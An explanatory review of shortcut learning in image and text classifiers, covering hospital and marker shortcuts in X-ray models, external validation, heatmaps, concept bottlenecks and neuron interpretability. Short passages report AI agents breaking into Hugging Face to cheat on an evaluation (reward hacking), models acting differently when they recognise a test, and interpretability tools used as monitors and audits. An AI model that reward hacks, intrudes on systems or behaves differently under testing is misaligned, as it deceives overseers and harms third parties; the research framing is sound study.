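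Bias in Bios illustrates why Marks could be right. On the biased training set, a feature for "she" predicts the label at least as well as a feature for nursing. Nothing in that data would lead a probe to use the nursing feature instead, however cleanly the autoencoder separates the two. In SHIFT, a person rejects the feature for "she", but a standard comparison of probes doesn't include this step.

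## Finding a shortcut nobody suspected: outside hospitals and explanations

Most of the corrections above start from a shortcut that someone has already named. Even with SHIFT, which could in principle expose an unnamed shortcut, the researchers knew about gender before they read any features. Developers without a benchmark designer's knowledge must find the shortcut first. One way is external validation, testing a model on data from sites that supplied none of its training data. Another is to explain the model's predictions and have someone check the explanations for features that shouldn't matter. Some of the best-documented attempts to find shortcuts involve chest X-rays.

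### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient network in Indiana. They trained networks on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it.

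| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images pooled from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But it did no better within either training hospital than in Indiana, so the pooled score was misleadingly high. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. As a result, in nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUC, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other image is from NIH. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

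Scoring the two training hospitals separately would therefore have exposed the problem without any data from Indiana, because the shortcut was tied to which hospital each image came from, and the researchers had that on record. The Indiana result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Zech and colleagues drew five training sets, all with 10,000 patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

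| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the diagnosis correlated with the hospital, the better the networks did at the training hospitals and the worse they tended to do in Indiana. When the diagnosis was equally common at each training hospital, the gap almost disappeared. Balancing the data this way is a behavioural fix that requires knowing only where each image came from.

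Zech and colleagues made activation maps for a separate network trained to identify the hospital, so the maps don't show what the pneumonia network used. The separate network identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, and the maps showed that it responded strongly to the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token wouldn't have hidden the source.

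The researchers found another possible shortcut by looking through the images. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Even a model built for one hospital can therefore use the department an X-ray came from as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

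### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee audited the kind of COVID-19 radiograph classifier that many groups had built early in the pandemic. They had reason to suspect shortcuts before running any tests, because the usual training data took its COVID-19 images from one source and the rest from another. Any feature that distinguished the sources therefore also predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

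DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 408 X-rays collected from publications and websites, mostly of COVID-19 patients, and 112,120 NIH X-rays from before the pandemic. A second dataset came from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, where they expected fewer differences between the sources. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. On the dataset the networks weren't trained on, they report that AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one case and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

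The researchers tested two other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network didn't cause it. The gap also remained when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling is a less likely explanation.

Only then, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, did they try to pinpoint the shortcuts. They used three techniques:

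1. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows, image corners and the diaphragm.
2. A generative network learned to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse. It changed how opaque the lungs looked, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually accepted the altered images as the new class.
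3. The researchers then edited images by hand. In one pair, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

The generative network had learned from the images, not the classifiers, so on its own it could show only which shortcuts were available. The hand edits are the most direct evidence that the classifiers used them. Swapping the markers between the two X-rays raised the negative X-ray's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. It lowered the positive X-ray's probability only to about 99%, so the classifier was also using other features of the positive image.

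The outside test showed that something was wrong, the heatmaps and generated images suggested what the shortcuts were, and the edits confirmed the one based on markers. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. Their results support using explanations to diagnose a failure, but are weaker evidence that explanations alone would have revealed the problem, since the researchers already knew about the mixed sources and the drop in performance. In an account by the Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington, Janizek warned that a model can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only after looking at many.

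Researchers can also disagree about whether a region highlighted by a heatmap is a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues treated attention to the outline of the heart as a warning sign because radiologists don't routinely look there for COVID-19. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* lists the edges of the heart among the clinically relevant regions that its maps highlighted. Its maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations, which it describes as possible shortcuts.

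### How far scores fall in recent studies

Many developers still don't test their models on outside data. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8% of the studies reported external validation. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six models that had been tested on outside data, and all six did somewhat worse on it. AUC and accuracy fell slightly, and the largest drops were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients that a model correctly clears.

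Two studies from late 2026 show why it is hard to infer the cause of a performance drop from its size. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) trained chest X-ray networks on NIH data and tested them on two outside datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. *CalibCause* (2026) graded diabetic eye disease and excluded one image source, EyePACS, from training. It measured agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

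| Test | Familiar site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays at CheXpert, mean AUC for eight findings | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays at VinDr-CXR, mean AUC for ten findings | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| Share of lung oedema cases detected at CheXpert | 42.4% | 0.8% |
| Eye disease grades at EyePACS, agreement | 0.746 | 0.524 |

The first three rows come from the same network, a DenseNet-121. Its AUC fell slightly at CheXpert and rose at VinDr-CXR, probably because VinDr-CXR has cleaner labels. At CheXpert, the network missed almost every case of oedema (fluid in the lungs), though it still ranked patients with oedema above those without it fairly well, with an AUC above 0.82. The researchers had used NIH data to set the threshold, the score above which the network reports oedema, and that threshold was wrong for CheXpert. A developer who saw only the missed cases might look for a shortcut when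 moving the threshold would fix much of the problem.

In the eye study, part of the drop came from how people graded the images. When the researchers reset the boundaries between grades using 200 labelled EyePACS images, agreement rose from 0.524 to 0.597, recovering about a third of the drop. The same adjustment raised agreement by only 0.011 on familiar data. The rest of the drop combines the effects of a change in the images' appearance and a smaller training set, because leaving out EyePACS removed about two-thirds of the training images.

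Another eye-screening model, in *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 in internal tests but an accuracy of only 64.7% on 68 cases in a clinic. These measures aren't directly comparable, but the study did find that images of the same patients had appeared in both the training and test sets. Keeping each patient's images in one set lowered the average F1 score across diseases from 0.931 to 0.623, even though the hospital stayed the same. The study ranks this overlap as more important than the difference in how common disease was at the clinic.

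The main explanations for the performance drops in these studies are thresholds, graders, training-set size and repeated patients, not a feature that someone could remove from the images. Outside tests found real problems in every study, but counting each drop as a discovered shortcut would exaggerate how often models take shortcuts.

### A second hospital with the same habit

External validation does not correct a model by itself, and it requires labelled data from somewhere else. It can also miss a shortcut that works at the new site too. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network may learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse.

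Suppose a network reports a collapsed lung whenever it detects a tube, and never otherwise. Each hospital below tests it on 100 patients with a collapsed lung and 100 without.

| Hospital | Collapsed lung, tube visible | No collapsed lung, tube visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which supplied the training data | 80 | 4 | 88% |
| B, which also X-rays most patients after treatment | 78 | 5 | 86.5% |
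| C, which X-rays most patients before treatment | 10 | 4 | 53% |

At hospital B the network gets 78 + 95 = 173 of 200 patients right. Its accuracy is only 1.5 points lower than at hospital A, so it passes the outside test. In an emergency department where nobody has a tube yet, it would miss every collapsed lung. Testing at hospital C exposes the problem, but a developer wouldn't know to choose it without already suspecting that the timing of the X-ray matters.

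Hospital A's own data could also reveal the shortcut. Of its 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 20 had no tube, and the network missed all of them, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. But to compute that figure, someone has to record which patients had tubes, and adding more hospitals like B wouldn't help.

Shared shortcuts of this kind may account for some of the COVID-19 networks' AUC on the outside test, though the experiments don't measure how much. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in both datasets, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals.

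Outside tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scored outside patients by how much they differed from those at the development hospitals, and prediction errors rose with that difference in every setting. A gap between internal and external scores can therefore mean that the new hospital treats different patients. A developer who plans to use the model only on patients like those in the training data might reject it unnecessarily.

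### Can people spot an unknown shortcut?

Explanations might reveal the tube at hospital A, since a heatmap would highlight it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut when nobody knows what to look for. They planted one of three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of those images switched to the class with the planted shortcut, they counted the network as relying on it. In the "normal" networks used for comparison, fewer than 10% switched for any of the three shortcuts.

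The researchers tested four heatmap methods by measuring the structural similarity of pairs of heatmaps, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. For hand X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from the affected networks had similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. For the blur, the range was 0.13 to 0.21. So the heatmaps could confirm a visible shortcut on images that contained it, but not an invisible one.

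False alarms were common. When the researchers added the tag to images, the heatmaps for networks that ignored it still resembled the ideal tag-only heatmap, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81 across the three datasets. On dog photographs, the simplest method produced heatmaps that matched the ideal slightly better for networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than for networks that relied on it (0.71). A person who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network was using it.

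TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept such as "hospital tag", gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. But it can test only concepts that someone supplies. When the researchers tested only legitimate concepts, such as parts of the hand, the scores didn't show that a network relied on the tag.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible shortcuts, then asked everyone how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median answers.

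| Shown to participants | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty classifier, and that with a warning, only TCAV did. This is a fair reading of the scores, but the explanations weren't useless. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. The explanations seem to have made people a little less confident without showing them what was wrong. Half of the participants had limited or no familiarity with machine learning. Specialists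 might do better, but Delzer and Bender's difficulty in labelling heatmap clusters suggests that expertise isn't always enough.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that these measurements underestimate what explanations contain. They first object to the similarity scores. In a test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.996 on the measure that Adebayo and colleagues used for unknown shortcuts, and perfectly informative heatmaps scored 0.991. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity close to zero between random images, so the scores seem to depend heavily on how the images are prepared.

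Their alternative asks how well a classifier can tell from an explanation whether the network behind it relies on a shortcut:

1. Train 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without it.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing gives 0.5.

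They used two collections of simple artificial shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the shortcut.

| Explanation | dSprites, square | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. On 3dshapes, heatmaps revealed the shortcut almost every time, even for images that didn't contain it and belonged to a different class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person. The result doesn't contradict the user study, because the information is in a form that people can't read.

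Calling these shortcuts unknown is also an exaggeration, because the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted by whether they relied on that shortcut. A hospital with one suspicious network has no such collection, and to build it, the hospital would need to know the shortcut and have data without it. The experiments don't test whether a classifier trained on networks that rely on squares would recognise one that relies on stripes.

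At 80% accuracy, the classifier would also raise many false alarms if shortcuts were uncommon. Suppose 10 of 100 networks rely on a shortcut and the classifier misjudges 20% of each group. It would correctly flag 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag 18 of the other 90, so about 69% of its alarms would be false.

### What each route needs and misses

| | Testing at another hospital | Reading explanations |
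|---|---|---|
| Needs | Labelled images from a site with different habits | A way to compute the explanation, and someone who can judge which features are legitimate |
| Suggests a cause | No | Sometimes |
| Misses | Shortcuts that work at both sites | Shortcuts that people can't see or don't think to check |
| False alarms | Different patients, labels or thresholds can lower the score | Heatmaps can highlight features that the network ignores |

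It is hard to say whether outside tests or explanations raise more false alarms. Measuring the rate for outside tests would require a set of hospital models known to be free of shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues could create such a set only by planting the shortcuts themselves. No group in their user study saw scores from an outside test, so the study can't show whether such a score would have led more people to reject the faulty classifier.

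Outside tests and explanations fail in different situations, which is a reason to use both. A heatmap might reveal that a model relies on chest tubes, which an outside test can miss if both hospitals' images contain them. An outside test can reveal reliance on blur or stain colour, which heatmaps show poorly. On Camelyon17, for example, accuracy dropped at the fifth hospital, and plots of the images' colours then suggested why.

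Someone who already suspects a specific shortcut may not need outside hospitals or explanations. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checks datasets with networks that each respond to one named property, such as sharpness. If a network's output separates COVID-19 images from the others, that property predicts the diagnosis in the data. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. It can run before anyone trains a diagnostic model, so it shows only that a shortcut is available, not that a model uses it. A clean result applies only to the properties tested.

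## Whether shortcut removal rewards legible models

Developers have practical reasons to remove shortcuts, whatever they think about AI safety. If the best way to do it were to read a model's internals, they might come to prefer models whose internals people can read. The argument has three premises:

1. Shortcuts cost developers enough that removing them pays.
2. Reading internals removes shortcuts that behavioural methods cannot, or removes them more cheaply.
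3. The gain depends on building models with legible internals, and developers couldn't get it from better tools for reading ordinary models.

If all three hold, competition favours legible models. If reading a model's internals helps but works just as well on ordinary models, competition instead favours companies that make tools for reading them, and developers have no reason to change how they build models.

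### When removing a shortcut pays

A shortcut is a problem for a developer only when the model is used on cases that contradict it. Suppose a model is right in 99% of the cases where its shortcut works and 60% of the cases where it fails, and a corrected model is right in 94% of both. The correction then raises overall accuracy only if more than about 13% of cases contradict the shortcut. At 5%, as in the Waterbirds training set, it lowers accuracy from 97% to 94%. The correction could still be worthwhile if errors on the contradicting cases are at least three times as harmful as other errors, which might well be true of missing a collapsed lung in an emergency department.

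Buyers also have to notice the difference between a model that uses a shortcut and one that doesn't. The model with the shortcut looks better on ordinary test data, and in some fields, such as machine learning for brain-tumour scans, most studies report no test on outside data.

For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of a shortcut is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by means its developers didn't intend. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes this as a growing problem, though Goodfire develops interpretability tools and has an interest in saying so. Its example is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports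 that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The talks suggest some demand for tools that read models' internals, but not for a new kind of model, because Goodfire's detectors for reward hacking are probes on the activations of existing models.

### Two classifiers that agree on every label

The strongest case for reading internals is a problem that Marks calls discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. A developer has a written description of a task and two classifiers, C₁ and C₂. Let D be the full range of cases that the task covers and D_a an ambiguous part of it, where

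C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in D_a

Elsewhere the classifiers sometimes disagree, and one of them is more accurate over D as a whole. The developer has to identify the more accurate one. They may use examples from D_a and the classifiers' internal activations, but no labelled examples on which the classifiers disagree.

Labelled outputs can't show which classifier to pick. Suppose a rule uses only inputs from D_a, their labels and the two classifiers' answers, and picks C₁. Both classifiers give the same answers on D_a, so if their names are swapped, the rule still picks C₁, which is now the other classifier. The rule is right under one naming and wrong under the other, so it does no better than chance. More examples from D_a don't help. The losses in Group DRO, the error list in Just Train Twice and worst-group accuracy on a validation set are all computed from the same labels and answers,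 so they are the same for both classifiers. A developer could prefer the simpler classifier on general grounds, but nothing in the data would support that choice. On the biased biographies, ordinary training produced a classifier that relied mostly on gender.

Marks distinguishes a hard version, in which the developer has no task data from outside D_a, from a relaxed version, in which the developer has inputs from outside D_a but not their labels. If every bird in the training set had a matching background, the developer would have no pictures of waterbirds on land in the hard version, and only unlabelled ones in the relaxed version. Both versions allow general unlabelled data, such as a language model's pretraining text.

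With birds, the relaxed version is easy to escape, because anyone who knows birds can supply the labels. Marks has in mind tasks where people can't:

- One classifier judges whether a statement is true, and the other judges whether smart people would think it true. They agree on statements that people can check, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and may differ on the rest.
- A camera watches a diamond in a vault. One classifier predicts whether the diamond is still there, and the other predicts whether it appears on camera. They agree until someone tampers with the camera.

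Marks proposes finding the features that most affect each classifier's answers on D_a, having a person interpret them, and choosing the classifier with fewer suspicious features. SHIFT solved a simple instance of the hard version in roughly this way, with one classifier to judge instead of two.

### Objections, and Marks's replies

Telling a good feature from a bad one may be as hard as judging the model's behaviour. People currently interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes, which is still studying behaviour, only of a smaller part of the model. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" would be active on the same statements that people can check. Marks agrees, and expects the proposal to fail completely on that example.

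Marks suggests interpreting a feature by its role in the network, meaning which features activate it and which use it, though it is still unclear whether this would help. He also suggests looking for tasks where the wrong features are obvious. In the vault example, the bad classifier's answer must always depend on the camera, while the good one has much less need to depend on it. Marks considers this a fair test of the field, and would worry about interpretability tools that couldn't detect such a dependence. For the truth example, a commenter similarly suggested that something would be wrong if a classifier used a feature for how smart the questioner is to decide what to answer, and not merely how to phrase it. These replies narrow the claim quite a lot, since they imply that interpreting features is useful mainly when a bad feature is recognizably bad.

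Interpreting features may also bring in outside data. If people in SHIFT relied on general text to interpret the features, as another commenter suspected, the experiment was closer to the relaxed version. Marks doubts they did. With only the biased biographies, they couldn't have ruled out that a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but Marks considers that hypothesis a bit crazy. Marks accepts that such hypotheses could be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour.

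A more practical objection is that a few disambiguating examples are often easy to get. When two classifiers give different yes-or-no answers, exactly one is right, so each label for such an example favors one of them. If the better classifier is right on 90% of the disagreements, the majority of three labels identifies it 97% of the time, and the majority of five 99% of the time. DivDis uses this idea. It trains a network with several last layers that all fit the labelled data but rely on different information, and then someone uses labelled validation examples to pick the best one. A commenter who recommended DivDis to Marks cited 97% accuracy on unlabelled images in a task about hair, but only 64% in one about age.

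Marks answers that exact agreement between models stands in for a limit on people's judgement. Few real models behave identically on every input, but a disagreement doesn't help if nobody can tell which answer is right. A researcher who commented on the proposal suggested separating this problem from bad behaviour that hasn't happened yet because it is rare or needs new conditions. Marks is mostly concerned with behaviour that people can't judge. The shortcuts in X-rays and tissue slides usually belong to the second group, because a specialist can label the case that exposes them once it turns up. Outside testing may supply such a case, and counterfactual distillation can sometimes create one even when a minority group has no examples.

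Two 2026 sources give different impressions of how often current AI systems put developers in Marks's position. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that models may recognise a test and act differently. But models that scored better on one such test also tended to behave better in real use, so behavioural testing was still informative. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is more worried. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) expects that people will catch fewer problems by reading models' outputs and written reasoning, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

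### Models that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is legible by design. It first scores an image for named concepts, such as "webbed feet" or "long beak", and then predicts the label from those scores. In the simplest version, the score for "waterbird" is

w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k

where c_i is the score for concept i and w_i is its weight. If "lake" has a large weight, anyone can see it. No one has to search for a shortcut direction or work out what a neuron does.

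Such a model can still take the shortcut. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested a linear and a non-linear version on Waterbirds, using bird and background concepts, and found that both versions relied on the background. The table shows the change in accuracy on the two worst groups, in percentage points, after retraining with only some of the concepts.

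| Concepts kept | Non-linear version | Linear version |
|---|---|---|
| Bird only | +10.1 and +6.4 | +13.3 and +13.1 |
| Background only | −10.4 and −11.7 | −11.1 and −7.5 |

Retraining on bird concepts requires someone to sort the concept names, but no counterexamples or group labels. This is good evidence that legible internals can make a correction easy. Deleting the background weights without retraining worked badly. In the non-linear version, accuracy rose by 39.7 points for landbirds on water, but fell by 23.2 points for waterbirds on land and 53.2 points for waterbirds on water. The linear version scored 0% on both of its worst groups. The remaining weights had been fitted to work alongside the background, so the models had too little evidence left to recognise a waterbird.

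Concept names can also be misleading. Suppose the model scores "long beak" at 0.9 for a bird on water and 0.7 for the same bird on land. The score carries information about the background, and deleting "lake" doesn't remove it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as information leakage, where concept scores encode something outside the set of concepts. Leakage makes the model harder to interpret and correct. One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before predicting the label. In the example, both scores become "yes", but rounding fails if the background changes a score enough to flip the answer. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) instead ties concepts to regions of the image, which should make it easier to see where a concept score comes from.

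*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, with one training run each. Concept-label leakage is the information a predicted concept carries about the label beyond what the concept's true value carries. Concept-concept leakage is the same for pairs of concepts.

| Design | Concept-label leakage | Concept-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
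| Concept embedding (a list of numbers for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based design looks best, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores are clean, and yet reading them wouldn't tell a developer why the model gave its answer. The concept embedding design is meant to recover accuracy lost to the bottleneck, but it leaks nearly twice as much as the standard design. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability depends fundamentally on which concepts the developer chose. If the list leaves out information the task needs, the model either predicts without it or leaks it through the listed concepts.

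The loss of accuracy may be small when the underlying model is good. On the biographies of nurses and professors, the concept bottleneck did better with larger language models. With the largest one Yin and colleagues tested, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. But that bottleneck was built on top of an ordinary language model, which wasn't designed to be legible. Developers can also add a bottleneck to an existing image network, so the success of concept bottlenecks doesn't show that the whole model needs to be built differently.

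Someone also has to decide which concepts the model shouldn't use. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asks people to flag concepts that seem misleading or unrelated to the class, then retrains the model to stop using them. For one type of model, it can use GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and cheap language model, to do the flagging, with instructions to reject any concept that isn't a physical attribute of the object. That rule suits Waterbirds, but on iWildCam it would reject habitat, which helps to identify animals at new cameras. Using a language model therefore saves time, but someone who knows the task is still needed.

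### Ordinary models are easier to read than researchers thought

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons don't. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These estimates come from a preliminary audit and depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job.

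In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer one. It reports that Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The same neurons became more readable because the tools improved, which counts against the view that legibility has to be built in.

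Cammarata's work on image networks suggests that design has a larger role in legibility. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early network. After architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Engineers had adopted those improvements to help deep layers learn, and the better legibility was a side effect. Competition can therefore produce more legible models even when no one is trying to make them legible.

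Two other studies support parts of this picture:

- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also give an example of a neuron that adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a gospel.
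- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. From a description alone, a second model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata uses too loose a definition of a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also doubts that reading neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture, because harmless-looking neurons could do something harmful in combination. This objection also applies to shortcuts. A network could recognise gender from separate neurons for beards, make-up and hairstyles, each with one clear meaning, and a person would have to notice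 that together they indicate gender.

Readable neurons have already been useful for some related tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text without labels or extra training. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped to check whether models had "unlearned" hazardous knowledge, and most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer might use neurons in the same way to check whether a shortcut has been removed or only hidden, but neither study tests this.

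Other tools translate a model's activity into text without analyzing its parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being understandable or true, but they became more informative as it went on. In tests where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed without the model's training data. The researchers also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

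Lindsey reports that tools of this kind now support Anthropic's production monitors, but aren't reliable enough to be the primary defence. Anthropic's team has also moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams are putting more effort into tools for the models that companies already build. This counts against the third premise, although the teams may be doing it partly because nobody has a competitive legible model to study.

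### What the two routes cost

Behavioural methods and interpretability-guided fixes need different things from the developer:

| Cost | Labels and outputs only | Reading internals |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels | Usually needed for tuning; 119 images were enough for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds | Not always needed for the correction, but useful for checking it |
| New data | Counterexamples or another site, if the training data have none | None for SHIFT; edited images for counterfactual distillation |
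| Expert time | Knowing what to label, then labelling it | Judging 67 features in SHIFT, or 300 edited follicle images |
| Computing | Under 5% extra for Group DRO; a small regression for a new last layer | Training an autoencoder or similar tool, unless people read neurons directly |

None of these experiments measured people's time for both routes, but a rough calculation shows that the faster route depends on how rare counterexamples are. Suppose a developer wants ten counterexamples and takes five seconds to check each image or two minutes to judge each feature. Judging 67 features takes about two and a quarter hours. Finding ten counterexamples takes about 17 minutes if 5% of images contradict the shortcut, but nearly 14 hours if 0.1% do. With these invented times, judging features is faster when fewer than about 0.6% of images are counterexamples, and searching fails if there are none.

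The calculation assumes that the developer knows what to look for, which favours labelling, and that people judge features correctly, which favours reading. The figures also change when the checks need specialists. Checking whether a bird is on water is quick, but checking whether an edited tissue image still shows a tumour requires a pathologist.

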